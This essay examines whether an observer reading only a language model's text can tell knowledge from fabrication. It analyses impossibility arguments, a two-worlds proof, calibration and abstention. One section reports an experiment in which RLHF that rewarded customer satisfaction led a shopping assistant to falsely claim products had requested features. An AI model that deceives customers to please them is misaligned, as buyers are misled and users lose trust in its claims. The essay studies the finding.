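# Can a Language Model's Text Alone Show What It Knows and What It Invents? The Impossibility Arguments

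## Knowledge, fabrication and what an observer of text can see

A large language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time, using probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. These models answer many questions correctly. They also produce fluent, specific statements without any supporting information available to them, including dates, book titles and whole scientific studies. This is commonly called hallucination, but researchers use that word for several different things. Fabrication is a narrower term for a specific claim that a model produces without information that supports it, whether or not the claim is true.

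A fabricated answer, read on its own, can look just like a correct one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Several authors have argued that nobody who sees only a model's words can reliably tell what it knows from what it makes up. Mason and Anand (2026) make the claim most directly in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, stating it as theorems with accompanying specifications in TLA+, a language for describing systems, and proofs in Lean, a proof-checking program. The strength of such a claim depends on what counts as knowledge, what the observer sees, and how often a "reliable" observer may be wrong.

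### From a query to a text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model converts the query's tokens and their positions into numbers and passes them through many layers of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. In these layers, a mechanism called attention determines how much each token contributes to the processing of the others. The output is a probability, for every token in the vocabulary, that it comes next. A separate step picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the whole calculation until it picks a marker that ends the response. These steps determine the probability of each possible response to a given query. In the proofs, the model's policy is the rule that assigns these probabilities.

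The user normally sees only the tokens that the program picked. Suppose a model is completing a sentence about the month of someone's birth. In one case it gives March a probability of 97% and three other months 1% each. In another it gives four months, March among them, 25% each. A random draw can land on March both times, and the user reads "March" both times. The difference lies in the entropy of the two distributions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

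H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy is about 0.24 bits in the first case and 2 bits in the second. Per-token entropy is this quantity calculated at each step of generation. Low entropy means only that the model's probabilities are concentrated, possibly on a wrong month.

Text-only observation means seeing the output words and none of the computation behind them, as in an ordinary chat window. Some programming interfaces also return the logarithm of each token's probability, and Mason and Anand do not count those interfaces as text-only.

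A reader can recover some of the hidden spread of possible answers by asking the same question again. If a model gives three different birthdays for someone in three attempts, the text alone is good evidence that it had no settled answer. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates random, plausible inventions from falsehoods that persist because the training data contained them. Asking again may not expose the persistent ones, since they can come back the same on every attempt. Anyone arguing about what text reveals therefore has to specify whether the observer sees one response or many.

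### Truth, support and visibility

Take an invented person, the hydrologist Marta Oldenkamp, and a model that returns four statements about her life.

| Statement | What the training data held | The fact | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| She studied in Leiden | Several accurate articles | Leiden | True and supported: knowledge |
| She won the Delft Medal in 1988 | A wrong year, copied across many pages | 1989 | False but supported: a learned falsehood |
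| Her birthday is 14 June | Nothing | 14 June | True but unsupported: a fabrication |
| Her thesis was about tides | Nothing | Groundwater | False and unsupported: a fabrication |

A statement's truth depends on Oldenkamp's life, and its support depends on the information the model had. The birthday is a lucky guess. As Kalai and colleagues point out, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The medal is an error that the model repeated from its sources rather than invented. The wording doesn't help an observer tell these cases apart, because all four statements are equally plain and confident.

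Published definitions of hallucination classify the cases in this table differently. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, judge a response against the model's training data and its input, and treat factual accuracy as a separate property. In their example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. The 2024 Paris games made that answer out of date, but it agrees with the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination. They do count a description of "Storyhouse", a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. Kalai and colleagues instead count plausible falsehoods, which would include the medal and exclude the birthday. They note that the two definitions come closer if the training data contain no errors, because a false claim then cannot have support in the data. The definitions would still differ on the lucky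 birthday.

Philosophers' usage fits the table fairly well. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) says that knowledge requires a true belief for which the holder has adequate evidence or justification. By that standard, the medal statement is neither knowledge nor fabrication, so a judge limited to those two labels can't label it correctly.

"Having information" is less definite than the table suggests. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) traced models' errors back to large training collections and sorted them into three types. In Type A, the data contained the correct fact. In Type B, the data contained the error, or the model took a fact out of context. In Type C, the data contained neither the correct fact nor the incorrect one. When models named the wrong universities for US senators, the right ones were often in the data. But a model may not retain a fact that was in its training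 data. *HACK* (2025) instead tests whether the trained model encodes the correct fact in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and reports errors both with and without that knowledge. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses a behavioural test that counts knowledge as accessible if at least one tested condition, such as a different phrasing, brings out the correct answer. These standards can classify the same response differently. The definition of fabrication avoids part of this problem because it concerns the claim the model made. For example, if the data gave Leiden and the model wrote Utrecht, nothing supported Utrecht.

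Checking a claim shows whether it is true, but gives only indirect evidence of whether the model had support for it. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the model knew Oldenkamp's birthday and that it picked one of 365 dates at random. If the date is right, the odds that the model knew it rise to 365 to 1. With the same starting odds, a correct answer to a yes-or-no question raises them only to 2 to 1. Truth is therefore good evidence of support for detailed claims, but poor evidence for coarse ones.

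### Who judges, and from what

A judge is a person or program that decides, from what it observes, whether a response is knowledge or fabrication. The model can be its own judge. It computes the probabilities, but when a user asks whether it is sure, its reply is more text from the same process and need not match those probabilities. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a form of self-judging that does not depend on stated confidence. Each of four leading models answered the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers to each question were consistent. If they were, the system kept the first answer, and if not, it gave none. This reduced the number of both wrong and right answers.

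A second program can also do the judging. For computer code, Ravichander and colleagues extracted every software package that a response imported and looked it up in the Python Package Index, the public register of such packages. For scientific references, they searched the Semantic Scholar database. Where a simple lookup was not enough, they often used another language model. On samples of 100 items, its verdicts agreed with human annotation 91% of the time for summaries, 92% for simplified texts and 83% for descriptions of historical meetings that could not have happened. The package lookup also shows that a false claim can still have support in the training data. Many of the non-existent packages appeared there by name, so the models had not invented them.

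Human readers bring their own knowledge and can consult sources, but their time is expensive, so Ravichander and colleagues automated the work. Mason and Anand allow their judge, which they call a supervisor, to be human, automated or a mixture. Their argument depends on what the judge observes and how much checking it can do. A program that reads per-token entropy and a person with a library both have information beyond the text, so neither one's success would refute a claim about text alone.

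### Always right, or right more often than chance

Two situations are indistinguishable to an observer who sees exactly the same thing in both. Suppose a model can produce the sentence "Her birthday is 14 June" both when it knows the date and when it is guessing. A judge who sees only that sentence and follows a fixed rule will give the same verdict in both situations, and will be wrong in one of them. A judge who flips a coin will sometimes be wrong in either situation. So no judge who sees only the text can be right every time. This is a worst-case result, and one such pair of situations is enough to prove it.

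It leaves open how often the judge fails. Imagine 1,000 responses, half of them knowledge and half fabrication. Suppose that 980 contain some reliable clue in the wording, and that the other 20 consist of ten known answers and ten fabricated ones with identical texts. A judge who reads every clue correctly and guesses on the rest will be right about 990 times on average. In general, when the two kinds are equally common, the best possible text-only judge has an accuracy of

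½ + ½D, where D = ½ Σ |P(text | knowledge) − P(text | fabrication)|

and the sum runs over all possible texts. D measures how far apart the two collections of texts are. In the example it is 0.98. The judge can be perfect only if D is 1, when no text ever occurs in both collections. The judge is reduced to chance only if D is 0, when every text is exactly as likely under knowledge as under fabrication. To prove that a judge cannot always tell, it is enough to show that D is below 1. To prove that a judge cannot beat chance, one has to show that D is 0, and that is a far stronger statement about how models write.

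Experiments usually report average performance as an AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. For example, the positive cases could be fabrications and the score could be the number of words in the response. If two fabrications have 40 and 25 words and two known answers have 30 and 10, there are four pairs of one fabrication and one known answer. The fabrication is longer in every pair except 25 against 30, so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect, as is 0 once the ranking is reversed.

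On real responses, Mason and Anand measured an AUC of 0.63 for length alone, because fabrications in their test tended to be longer. That is better than chance but far too weak to trust on any single answer. Their claim that text carries "no reliable signal" is fair if "reliable" sets a high bar, but it would be wrong to say that text carries no signal at all.

### Calibration and abstention

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 30% confidence to each of 200 answers, about 60 should be correct. Calibration differs from AUC, which measures how well the model's confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. A model that gives 50% confidence to every answer and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 because it never ranks one answer above another. Calibration also doesn't prevent fabrication. A model with no information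 about a birthday could be well calibrated by giving each of 365 dates equal probability, but a random draw would still produce a specific date.

A model can instead abstain, with a response such as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues work out when abstaining gives a better expected score than answering. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, a model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%. With no penalty, as in most tests of accuracy, the threshold is zero, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters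 of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstained far more and made many fewer errors.

If a model abstained whenever it lacked support, every specific answer it gave would be supported, and a reader who knew the model behaved this way could recognize supported answers from the text alone. Recognizing them is harder when a model sometimes answers without support in the same style it uses when it has support.

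### What an impossibility theorem says

An impossibility theorem applies to every system that meets its stated assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet. Better engineering cannot get around the theorem unless the new system breaks one of those assumptions.

Mason and Anand take their inspiration from a theorem of this kind about computer networks. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive and even one machine may fail, no fixed procedure can guarantee that the remaining machines will reach agreement. The remaining machines can't tell a crashed machine from a very slow one, because both are silent. If engineers can guarantee a maximum delay, a machine that stays silent beyond that limit must have crashed, and the theorem no longer applies. Mason and Anand borrow the idea of two situations that look alike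 to an observer, but they don't claim that their result formally corresponds to the 1985 theorem.

Impossibility claims about language models have similar ways around them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, accepts that no model can reach 100% accuracy because some questions are unanswerable. It still denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. A proof that every model must sometimes be wrong has to rule out abstention or account for it. Similarly, an argument that assumes an observer sees only text doesn't apply to a system that also returns token probabilities.

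Such theorems are conditional on their definitions and assumptions, and they do not show whether real systems meet them. Mason and Anand describe their own theorems this way. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but they call the step from those definitions to the behaviour of actual language models an informal argument.

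## Informal arguments from the limits of text

Some arguments that text cannot reveal fabrication start from familiar facts about language models, such as their ability to sound certain about anything, and use no formal definitions. To become proofs, these arguments need a further premise about how often a model produces the same words when it knows the answer and when it doesn't.

### Asking a model whether it is sure

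Suppose a reader asks for Marta Oldenkamp's birthday, gets "14 June", and asks the model if it is sure. The model answers "Yes". According to the regress argument, the reader is no better off:

1. A model can output "14 June" with or without supporting information, so the reader needs a reason to trust it.
2. "Yes" is more text from the same model, which can also output it with or without supporting information.
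3. The same goes for every later reply.

On this argument, no series of replies can confirm the first answer. Mason and Anand make a similar point about follow-up questions, training in hedged language and stacks of judges, which all "operate entirely within the text channel".

The best reply to the regress is that a model's "Yes" can be evidence, though not proof, without further confirmation from the model. It is informative if the model says "Yes" more often after known answers than after fabricated ones. Suppose it does so 90% of the time after known answers and 60% of the time after fabrications, and otherwise backs down. A reader who started with even odds should put the chance that the model knew the answer at 60% after a "Yes" and at 20% if it backs down. The reader does need to know those two rates, and can learn them only by checking earlier answers against the facts, which ends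 the regress.

An impossibility proof would have to assume that every possible line of questioning produces the same replies, equally often, whether the model knew its first answer or made it up. That is a strong assumption, because repeating a question can expose a guess. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai when asked repeatedly.

### Signs of honesty that training can copy

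Readers often look for hedges, citations and statements of confidence. The trainability argument is that none of these can be relied on:

1. A sign of knowledge is useful only if it tends to appear with knowledge.
2. Developers can train a model to use any pattern of words more or less often.
3. The model can learn the pattern without learning when it is appropriate.

No sign in the text guarantees that the model knows. In Mason and Anand's example, a model learns to add "I'm not certain" regardless of what it knows. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives a reason to expect this from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people prefer. The paper argues that people reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which shows whether a response is true. This claim is too sweeping where raters can check the answer, but plausible where they cannot.

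*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what such training can do in a simulated shop where an assistant had product data and the customer could see only prices. The customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers set the assistant's data on the cheapest product to show that the feature was present, absent or unspecified. Each case made up a third of the 3,600 scenarios. Another language model classified what the assistant claimed.

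In cases where its data did not specify whether the feature was present, Llama-3-8b fabricated claims that it was. It did so in 20.9% of these cases before RLHF and in 84.5% after RLHF that rewarded customer satisfaction. The share in which it admitted uncertainty fell from 62.3% to 9.7%.

Their figures also make it possible to calculate how far a customer could trust each kind of claim:

| The assistant's claim | Matched its data before RLHF | Matched its data after RLHF |
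|---|---:|---:|
| The feature is present | 73% | 39% |
| The feature is absent | 75% | 79% |
| It is uncertain | 64% | 57% |

A customer who ignored the assistant and always assumed that the feature was present would be right 33% of the time. After training, which rewarded the assistant for saying that the feature was present, a customer who believed that claim would be right only slightly more often. The assistant's denials were still good evidence, because training had not rewarded false ones.

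Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's "beliefs" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They compared these with its claims using an index that is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. They attribute the rise less to confusion about the facts than to a weaker commitment to reporting them. This fits the trainability argument well, although the experiment used small models from 2023 and 2024 and rewarded immediate satisfaction instead of accuracy.

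The best reply is that training can also strengthen the connection between words and knowledge, as when developers reward a model for stating confidence that matches its accuracy. Some signs are also harder to copy than others. Any model can learn the format of a citation, but citing a real paper that supports the claim requires information about that paper. A proof that no text can be trusted would have to show that training can produce a fabricating model whose responses match a knowledgeable model's in every respect, including accuracy, and not just that training can sometimes detach a sign from knowledge.

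### How people manage with testimony

The regress and trainability arguments do not show that words are worthless as evidence, because they also apply to human testimony. Testimony is only words too, and people can learn to sound certain when they are wrong. Courts still learn from witnesses by questioning them, checking their past reliability and comparing different people's accounts. These methods work less consistently on language models.

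Cross-examination makes an invented story harder to maintain, because a witness who wasn't at the scene can't answer unexpected questions from memory and has to make up details that fit everything else. Staying consistent is easier for a model within a single conversation, because it receives the whole conversation as input each time it replies. Asking the same question in a new conversation removes that help, much like interviewing a witness twice without showing them their first statement.

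An examiner can also ask for checkable details. Suppose a model names Oldenkamp's university, thesis subject and supervisor, and a guess at each would have an independent one-in-ten chance of being right. The chance of guessing all three is one in 1,000, so correct details would be strong evidence that the model has information about her. But someone has to look them up, so the judge is no longer relying on the text alone. A human witness also risks prosecution for perjury. The nearest equivalent for a model is a penalty during training, which developers can apply only to errors they detect.

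In their argument about stacks of judges, Mason and Anand assume that no judge may ask the model further questions, so the argument does not cover cross-examination.

Track records carry over best. A developer can ask one model thousands of questions with known answers, far more than a court could ask a witness. A judge who sees only the text of a new answer can then use the record to help interpret it. But the record only gives how often the model is right on a type of question. A model that is right about 98% of capital cities and 5% of hydrologists' birthdays may have an excellent average, but its answer about Oldenkamp would still probably be wrong. Developers also replace models often, and each new version needs a new record.

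Agreement between language models is evidence that a claim is true, but weaker evidence than the same agreement between people who learned the fact separately. Two runs of the same model use the same parameters, and different companies train their models on much of the same writing, so their answers are less independent. If two strangers each invent a birthday by choosing randomly from 365 dates, they have a 1 in 365 chance of agreeing. If two models with no information each choose 1 January half the time, they will agree on that date in a quarter of cases. Two models may also agree that Oldenkamp won the Delft Medal in 1988 because both were trained on copies of the same error.

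Someone reading a single response from an unfamiliar model cannot question the model, does not know how accurate it has been, and has no second account to compare. The regress and trainability arguments are much more persuasive in that setting than when the reader can ask questions and keep a record of the model's accuracy.

### Form without truth

Another argument begins with how language models learn. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey. Those intents concern something outside language. Someone who asks when Malala Yousafzai was born is asking about a person, for instance. Their argument runs as follows:

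1. A language model learns only to predict sequences of words or characters.
2. Meaning connects those sequences to something outside language.
3. The sequences alone do not contain enough information to recover the connection.

They conclude that a system with only this training cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

Bender and Koller's best-known illustration involves two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear chases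 A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it does not know what the words refer to.

Bender and Koller put a similar request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" That failure is weak evidence about current models, but their main argument does not depend on it. In their second example, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but is never shown a program running. They think it unreasonable to expect such a model to execute a program correctly. They acknowledge that the code would include tests that pair inputs with expected outputs. A learner equipped to interpret those tests would have some of the missing connection between code and what it does, so they count such a learner as having more than form.

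Bender and Koller's conclusion is about meaning, and a conclusion about truth needs a further argument. They themselves warn against confusing what a speaker intends to convey with the facts, since speakers can be mistaken or dishonest. Rehak (2025) makes such an argument in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, where he describes these systems as "formal language models, not knowledge models". He argues that they recombine patterns from their input texts, so truth is not a relevant criterion for what they produce.

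Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater give a philosophical version of the argument in "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024). They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced with indifference to truth. As Liang and colleagues explain, the three philosophers distinguish "hard" bullshit, which misleads the audience about the speaker's motives, from "soft" bullshit, which is indifferent to truth but has no hidden agenda. They argue that chatbots are indifferent to truth because they merely predict likely words.

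In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) replies that Frankfurt's concept requires an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script, for example, does not care whether the lines are true, but is not bullshitting. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* similarly objects that the concept applies only to agents that can know things, and that language models cannot. Even Rehak, who accepts the argument from form, denies that these systems can "carelessly talk nonsense", because he thinks they lack the motives and internal state that carelessness requires.

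These objections concern the label. Routledge's more important reply is that a system can track truth indirectly. A compass responds only to a magnetic field, but it helps a traveller find north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also completes a true sentence. How well this works depends on the quality of the training data and later training. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance. Given that concession, their argument shows little about reliability, because an indifferent source can still be accurate.

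The shop experiment gives some support to the compass reply. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8b's claims matched its data in 87.5% of the cases where the feature was present, 61.9% where it was absent and 62.3% where it was unspecified. This shows that a model's claims can follow the information it receives, even if the model does not understand what a product is. It does not show contact with anything outside language, because the product data reached the model as text.

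The octopus example gives even less support to the claim that readers cannot detect fabrication. A sees only text, yet Bender and Koller expect the octopus's messages to expose it eventually. To prove that readers cannot detect fabrication, one would have to assume that a model trained on word sequences is equally likely to produce a claim whether or not its data support it. But training is meant to make the model's probabilities depend on the data. A model that has learned from several articles placing Oldenkamp in Leiden should name Leiden more often than one that has learned nothing about her.

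### Crashed machines and slow machines

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's 1985 theorem about computer networks suggests how to turn an intuition about limited observation into a proof. Mason and Anand replace the theorem's crashed and slow machines with a model that has knowledge and one that fabricates plausibly.

In the network, the situations look alike because the rules of the problem set no limit on delay, although Mason and Anand call the network "partially asynchronous". With text, nothing comparable guarantees that a known answer and a fabricated one will have the same words, so someone has to find such a pair or assume that one exists.

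The 1985 proof also concerns a different failure, in which the machines never decide. It starts with a state in which they could still reach either of two decisions, and shows that some timing of messages can keep both possible forever. A judge reading a response can always give a verdict, but the verdict may be wrong.

Computer scientists have worked around the impossibility result for agreement between machines by designing procedures in which the machines make random choices and reach agreement with probability 1. Random choices do not help a judge faced with two identical texts, because they add no information about where the texts came from.

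The analogy proves that a judge must sometimes fail only if we add the premise that at least one text can come from either knowledge or fabrication.

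## The two-worlds argument

Mason and Anand's first theorem concerns two worlds in which a language model receives the same question, but the question has an answer in only one of them. Their example is "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In one world, Dr. Yamamoto published the study, so an honest model reports its conclusion. In the other, there is no such researcher or study, so an honest model abstains. Mason and Anand prove that no model can do both from the question alone.

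The proof is valid, but its set-up leaves out the model's training data, hedged replies, the limits of what the model knows, and anyone who reads its output.

### Policies, worlds and honesty

A world state, w, is one complete way the facts could be. A policy, π, gives the probability π(r | q) of each response r to a query q. One possible response is abstention, which Mason and Anand write as ⊥. The policy takes only the query as input, so it has no access to the facts when it responds.

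Each query q has a truth status U(q, w) in each world w. The status is 1 if the query has a verifiable answer in that world, and 0 if the query is unanswerable or its answer is unknown there.

A policy is epistemically honest in world w, with margin ε, if it meets two conditions:

- If U(q, w) = 1, there is a correct response that the policy gives with probability at least 1 − ε.
- If U(q, w) = 0, the policy abstains with probability at least 1 − ε.

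The margin is the failure rate the definition allows. With a margin of 0.1, a model must answer an answerable question correctly at least 90% of the time and abstain from an unanswerable one at least 90% of the time.

The theorem also requires an ambiguity condition, that at least one query has an answer in some world w_A and no answer in another world w_B. Almost any question about a named person or publication meets this condition, because the person or publication might not have existed.

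### The proof

With a margin of 0.1, the proof runs as follows for the Yamamoto question:

1. The policy depends only on the query, so it gives each response the same probability in both worlds.
2. To be honest in w_A, it must give the study's conclusion with probability at least 0.9.
3. To be honest in w_B, it must abstain with probability at least 0.9.
4. Stating the conclusion and abstaining are different responses, so their probabilities add up to at least 1.8.
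5. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so no such policy exists.

For any margin ε, the two requirements add up to 2(1 − ε), which is greater than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the contradiction disappears, because a policy that states the conclusion half the time and abstains the other half meets both requirements, although it gives the wrong response half the time in each world.

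The bound is 0.5 because two responses have to share a total probability of 1, and it rises with more worlds. Suppose that in a third world the study exists and reached the opposite conclusion. The policy must now give three different responses, each with probability at least 1 − ε, which is impossible if ε is below 2/3. If a person's birthday could fall on any of 365 dates, and in one more world the person never existed, there are 366 worlds, and no policy can be honest in all of them unless ε is at least 365/366.

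The definition is stricter than it needs to be in requiring a single correct response to have probability 1 − ε. A model that always states the right conclusion but divides its probability equally among ten wordings would fail. Adding the probabilities of all correct wordings fixes this without affecting the proof.

The theorem concerns honesty in both worlds. A policy that only has to be honest in one world is simple, since it can always state the conclusion in w_A or always abstain in w_B. A real model operates in only one world, but the theorem would still be a problem for it if nothing about the model could depend on which world that is. The first step of the proof assumes this.

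### Training data come from the world

A trained model's parameters depend on its training data, and those data depend on the facts, even though the model does not look up the facts when it answers. If Dr. Yamamoto published a study, the training data may include the paper, its abstract and other papers that cite it, all of which would usually be absent if no study existed. The same training procedure would then produce different policies in w_A and w_B. The policy trained in w_A could report the study's conclusion and the one trained in w_B could abstain, and each would be honest in its own world. The theorem rules out only a single policy that is honest in both worlds.

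It therefore applies in full only when the two worlds would produce the same training data. Partial overlap gives a weaker limit, which follows from the standard theory of choosing between two hypotheses, as set out in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023). Let a be the chance that a model trained in w_A states the correct conclusion, and b the chance that a model trained in w_B abstains, both averaged over the data that training might have used. Then

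a + b ≤ 1 + D

where D is the distance between two distributions introduced earlier for texts, now applied to the training data that the two worlds would produce. The reason is that the chance of abstaining can differ between the worlds by at most D, and in w_A it is at most 1 − a.

If the data are the same in both worlds, D is 0 and the limit is Mason and Anand's. Suppose instead that a real study leaves a recognizable trace in the training data 90% of the time and a non-existent one never does. Then D is 0.9. A model that states the conclusion when its training data contain a trace, and otherwise abstains, acts correctly 90% of the time in w_A and 100% in w_B. On average, it meets the definition with a margin of 0.1 in both worlds.

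Some questions come close to the case of identical data. Data collected before an election cannot record who won it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models 750 questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended, without letting them search for information. Of the responses, 4.8% were correct and unhedged. Some outcomes are predictable from earlier data, so these may not all have been lucky guesses.

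Other examples include studies in print journals that nobody digitized and the birthdays of private individuals. Kalai and colleagues describe an idealized version in which the correct answer to each question is chosen independently at random, so a model can learn it only from data about that question. The two-worlds argument is sound for facts like these, but this does not show that it covers well-documented facts, because different worlds would leave very different records of them.

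### What retrieval changes

Many current systems search for documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Mason and Anand remark that their first theorem still holds for systems that use retrieval, tools or hidden reasoning, as long as the user sees only text. But a few paragraphs later they define a "grounded policy", which takes both the query and retrieved documents as input, and accept that it can represent different behaviour in the two worlds. They also write that access to the state of the world "escapes the representational impossibility".

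The later statements are right. Suppose a search finds Dr. Yamamoto's paper in w_A and nothing in w_B. A policy could state the conclusion with probability 0.95 when the search finds the paper and abstain with probability 0.95 when it does not. This policy is honest in both worlds with a margin of 0.1, and the user still sees only text. The first step of the proof fails because the policy's input now differs between the worlds.

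The remark does hold for hidden reasoning, because thinking longer about the same question with the same parameters gives a model no additional information about Dr. Yamamoto. It also holds if the search returns the same documents in both worlds. Mason and Anand warn that a web search may return pages containing the same fabrications the model would otherwise produce, so they ask for sources with verifiable origins. If several pages cite a Yamamoto study that never existed, retrieval may not help.

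Şenol and colleagues ran a test that resembles the two worlds, with documents in place of facts. They wrote synthetic documents about subjects such as law and medicine and asked the models a question about each one. In the main test they blacked out the part that contained the answer, and in a control test they restored it. The models performed almost perfectly in the control test. In the main test, their average score was 0.679 on a scale that combines restraint (abstaining or hedging) with how well stated confidence matches accuracy. Restraint made up 75% of that score because no answer could be correct, so the models held back between 57% and 91% of the time on average.

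A model can therefore answer a question when given one document and withhold an answer when given another, as a grounded policy should, though it does so imperfectly. Mason and Anand accordingly shift their case against retrieval from what a policy can represent to what training can teach, which is the subject of their second theorem.

### Replies that hedge

The fourth step of the proof assumes that no response can be honest in both worlds. That is true of a plain answer and a plain abstention, but people often give replies that are neither. A model might reply that it can't confirm the study exists, but that the study, if real, probably found that mitochondrial decay speeds up with age. If that was the study's conclusion in w_A, a reader there would get the right conclusion with a warning, and a reader in w_B would learn that the study may not exist, without being told anything false.

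If this hedged reply counts as honest in both worlds, a policy that always gives it is honest with a margin of zero, and the theorem fails for that question. Mason and Anand's definition prevents this by accepting only a correct response in w_A and only an abstention in w_B. In their experiment, they likewise counted a response that hedges and then fabricates as incorrect.

Like the accuracy tests that Kalai and colleagues criticize, Mason and Anand's definition gives no credit to hedged answers. There is a good reason for this strictness, since a model could attach the same warning to every answer, even the capital of France, and the warning would then tell readers nothing. But this only justifies penalizing warnings that appear everywhere, not ignoring those that appear where they should.

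Şenol and colleagues use four labels instead of two: abstention, hedged answer, unhedged correct answer and unhedged wrong answer. Their measure of restraint counts a hedge as an abstention, and another counts only unhedged errors as failures. By either measure, the hedged reply about Dr. Yamamoto would pass in both worlds.

Hedging can express doubt about whether the study exists, but it cannot supply the study's conclusion. If the model has no information about the study, its guess at the conclusion will often be wrong, with or without a warning. The reply that best reflects this lack of information is that the model has no record of such a study. That reply is accurate in both worlds, but it does not correctly answer the question in w_A, so the policy still fails the definition.

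### Honest ignorance

Under Mason and Anand's definition, whether a model is honest when it says "I don't know" depends on facts it may have no access to. This departs from the usual meaning of honesty. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it says only what it believes. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) similarly ties honesty to the limits of a model's knowledge and truthfulness to objective fact.

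In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define truthfulness and honesty mathematically. An answer is truthful if it matches the actual state of the world, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. They point out that an agent with limited knowledge can always be honest but may not be able to be truthful. They also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest. The two standards can differ when the agent lacks enough information, as it does in the two-worlds argument.

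Honesty and accuracy also differ in tests. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with the belief the model expresses when prompted separately, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the truth. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

Mason and Anand's definition is closer to a demand for complete and truthful answers. Consider what it implies when the training data contain nothing about the Yamamoto study:

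| The model's policy | If the study exists | If it does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | Fails the definition, but fabricates nothing | Meets the definition |
| Always state one conclusion | Meets the definition if the guess is right, but fabricates | Fails the definition and fabricates |

The definition therefore treats a fabrication that happens to be correct as honest and an accurate admission of ignorance as a failure. If the model gave Marta Oldenkamp's birthday, which it guessed correctly, at least 90% of the time, the definition would count that as a success. It would count the wrong year for her medal as a failure, although the model had learned that year from its sources.

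The problem is larger for a model that handles every question well. Suppose it is given 1,000 answerable questions and its training data support the right answers to 700. It answers those 700 correctly and responds "I don't know" to the other 300. The model separates knowledge from invention perfectly, yet it violates the definition 300 times. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple model of this kind, a program that answers from a database and a calculator, outputs "I don't know" for everything else, and never hallucinates. A printed encyclopaedia violates the definition in the same way, because its text would be the same whether or not an unrecorded Dr. Yamamoto existed.

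Real models can come fairly close to abstaining when their data contain nothing relevant. Şenol and colleagues asked 14 models 750 questions about invented people, organizations, places, concepts and works, like the Yamamoto question in w_B. The models' combined scores ranged from 0.106 to 0.932. Given how these scores weight restraint, the best model must have abstained or hedged at least 91% of the time, and the worst at most 14%. The true gap may be smaller, because automatic labels exaggerated the differences between models on a sample that people checked. These figures do not show how well a model separates real subjects from invented ones, since a model that refused every question would also show full restraint.

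Mason and Anand have reasons to define honesty by the world. Their first condition prevents a model from counting as honest by staying silent. *Truthful AI* notes that a system with no beliefs that makes no statements is technically both truthful and honest. A definition based on the world is also easier to test, because researchers can choose questions they know to be answerable or unanswerable, while it is harder to find out what a model believes. *Alignment for Honesty*, for example, has to assume that a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question is more likely to be made up than to reflect a false belief the model has learned.

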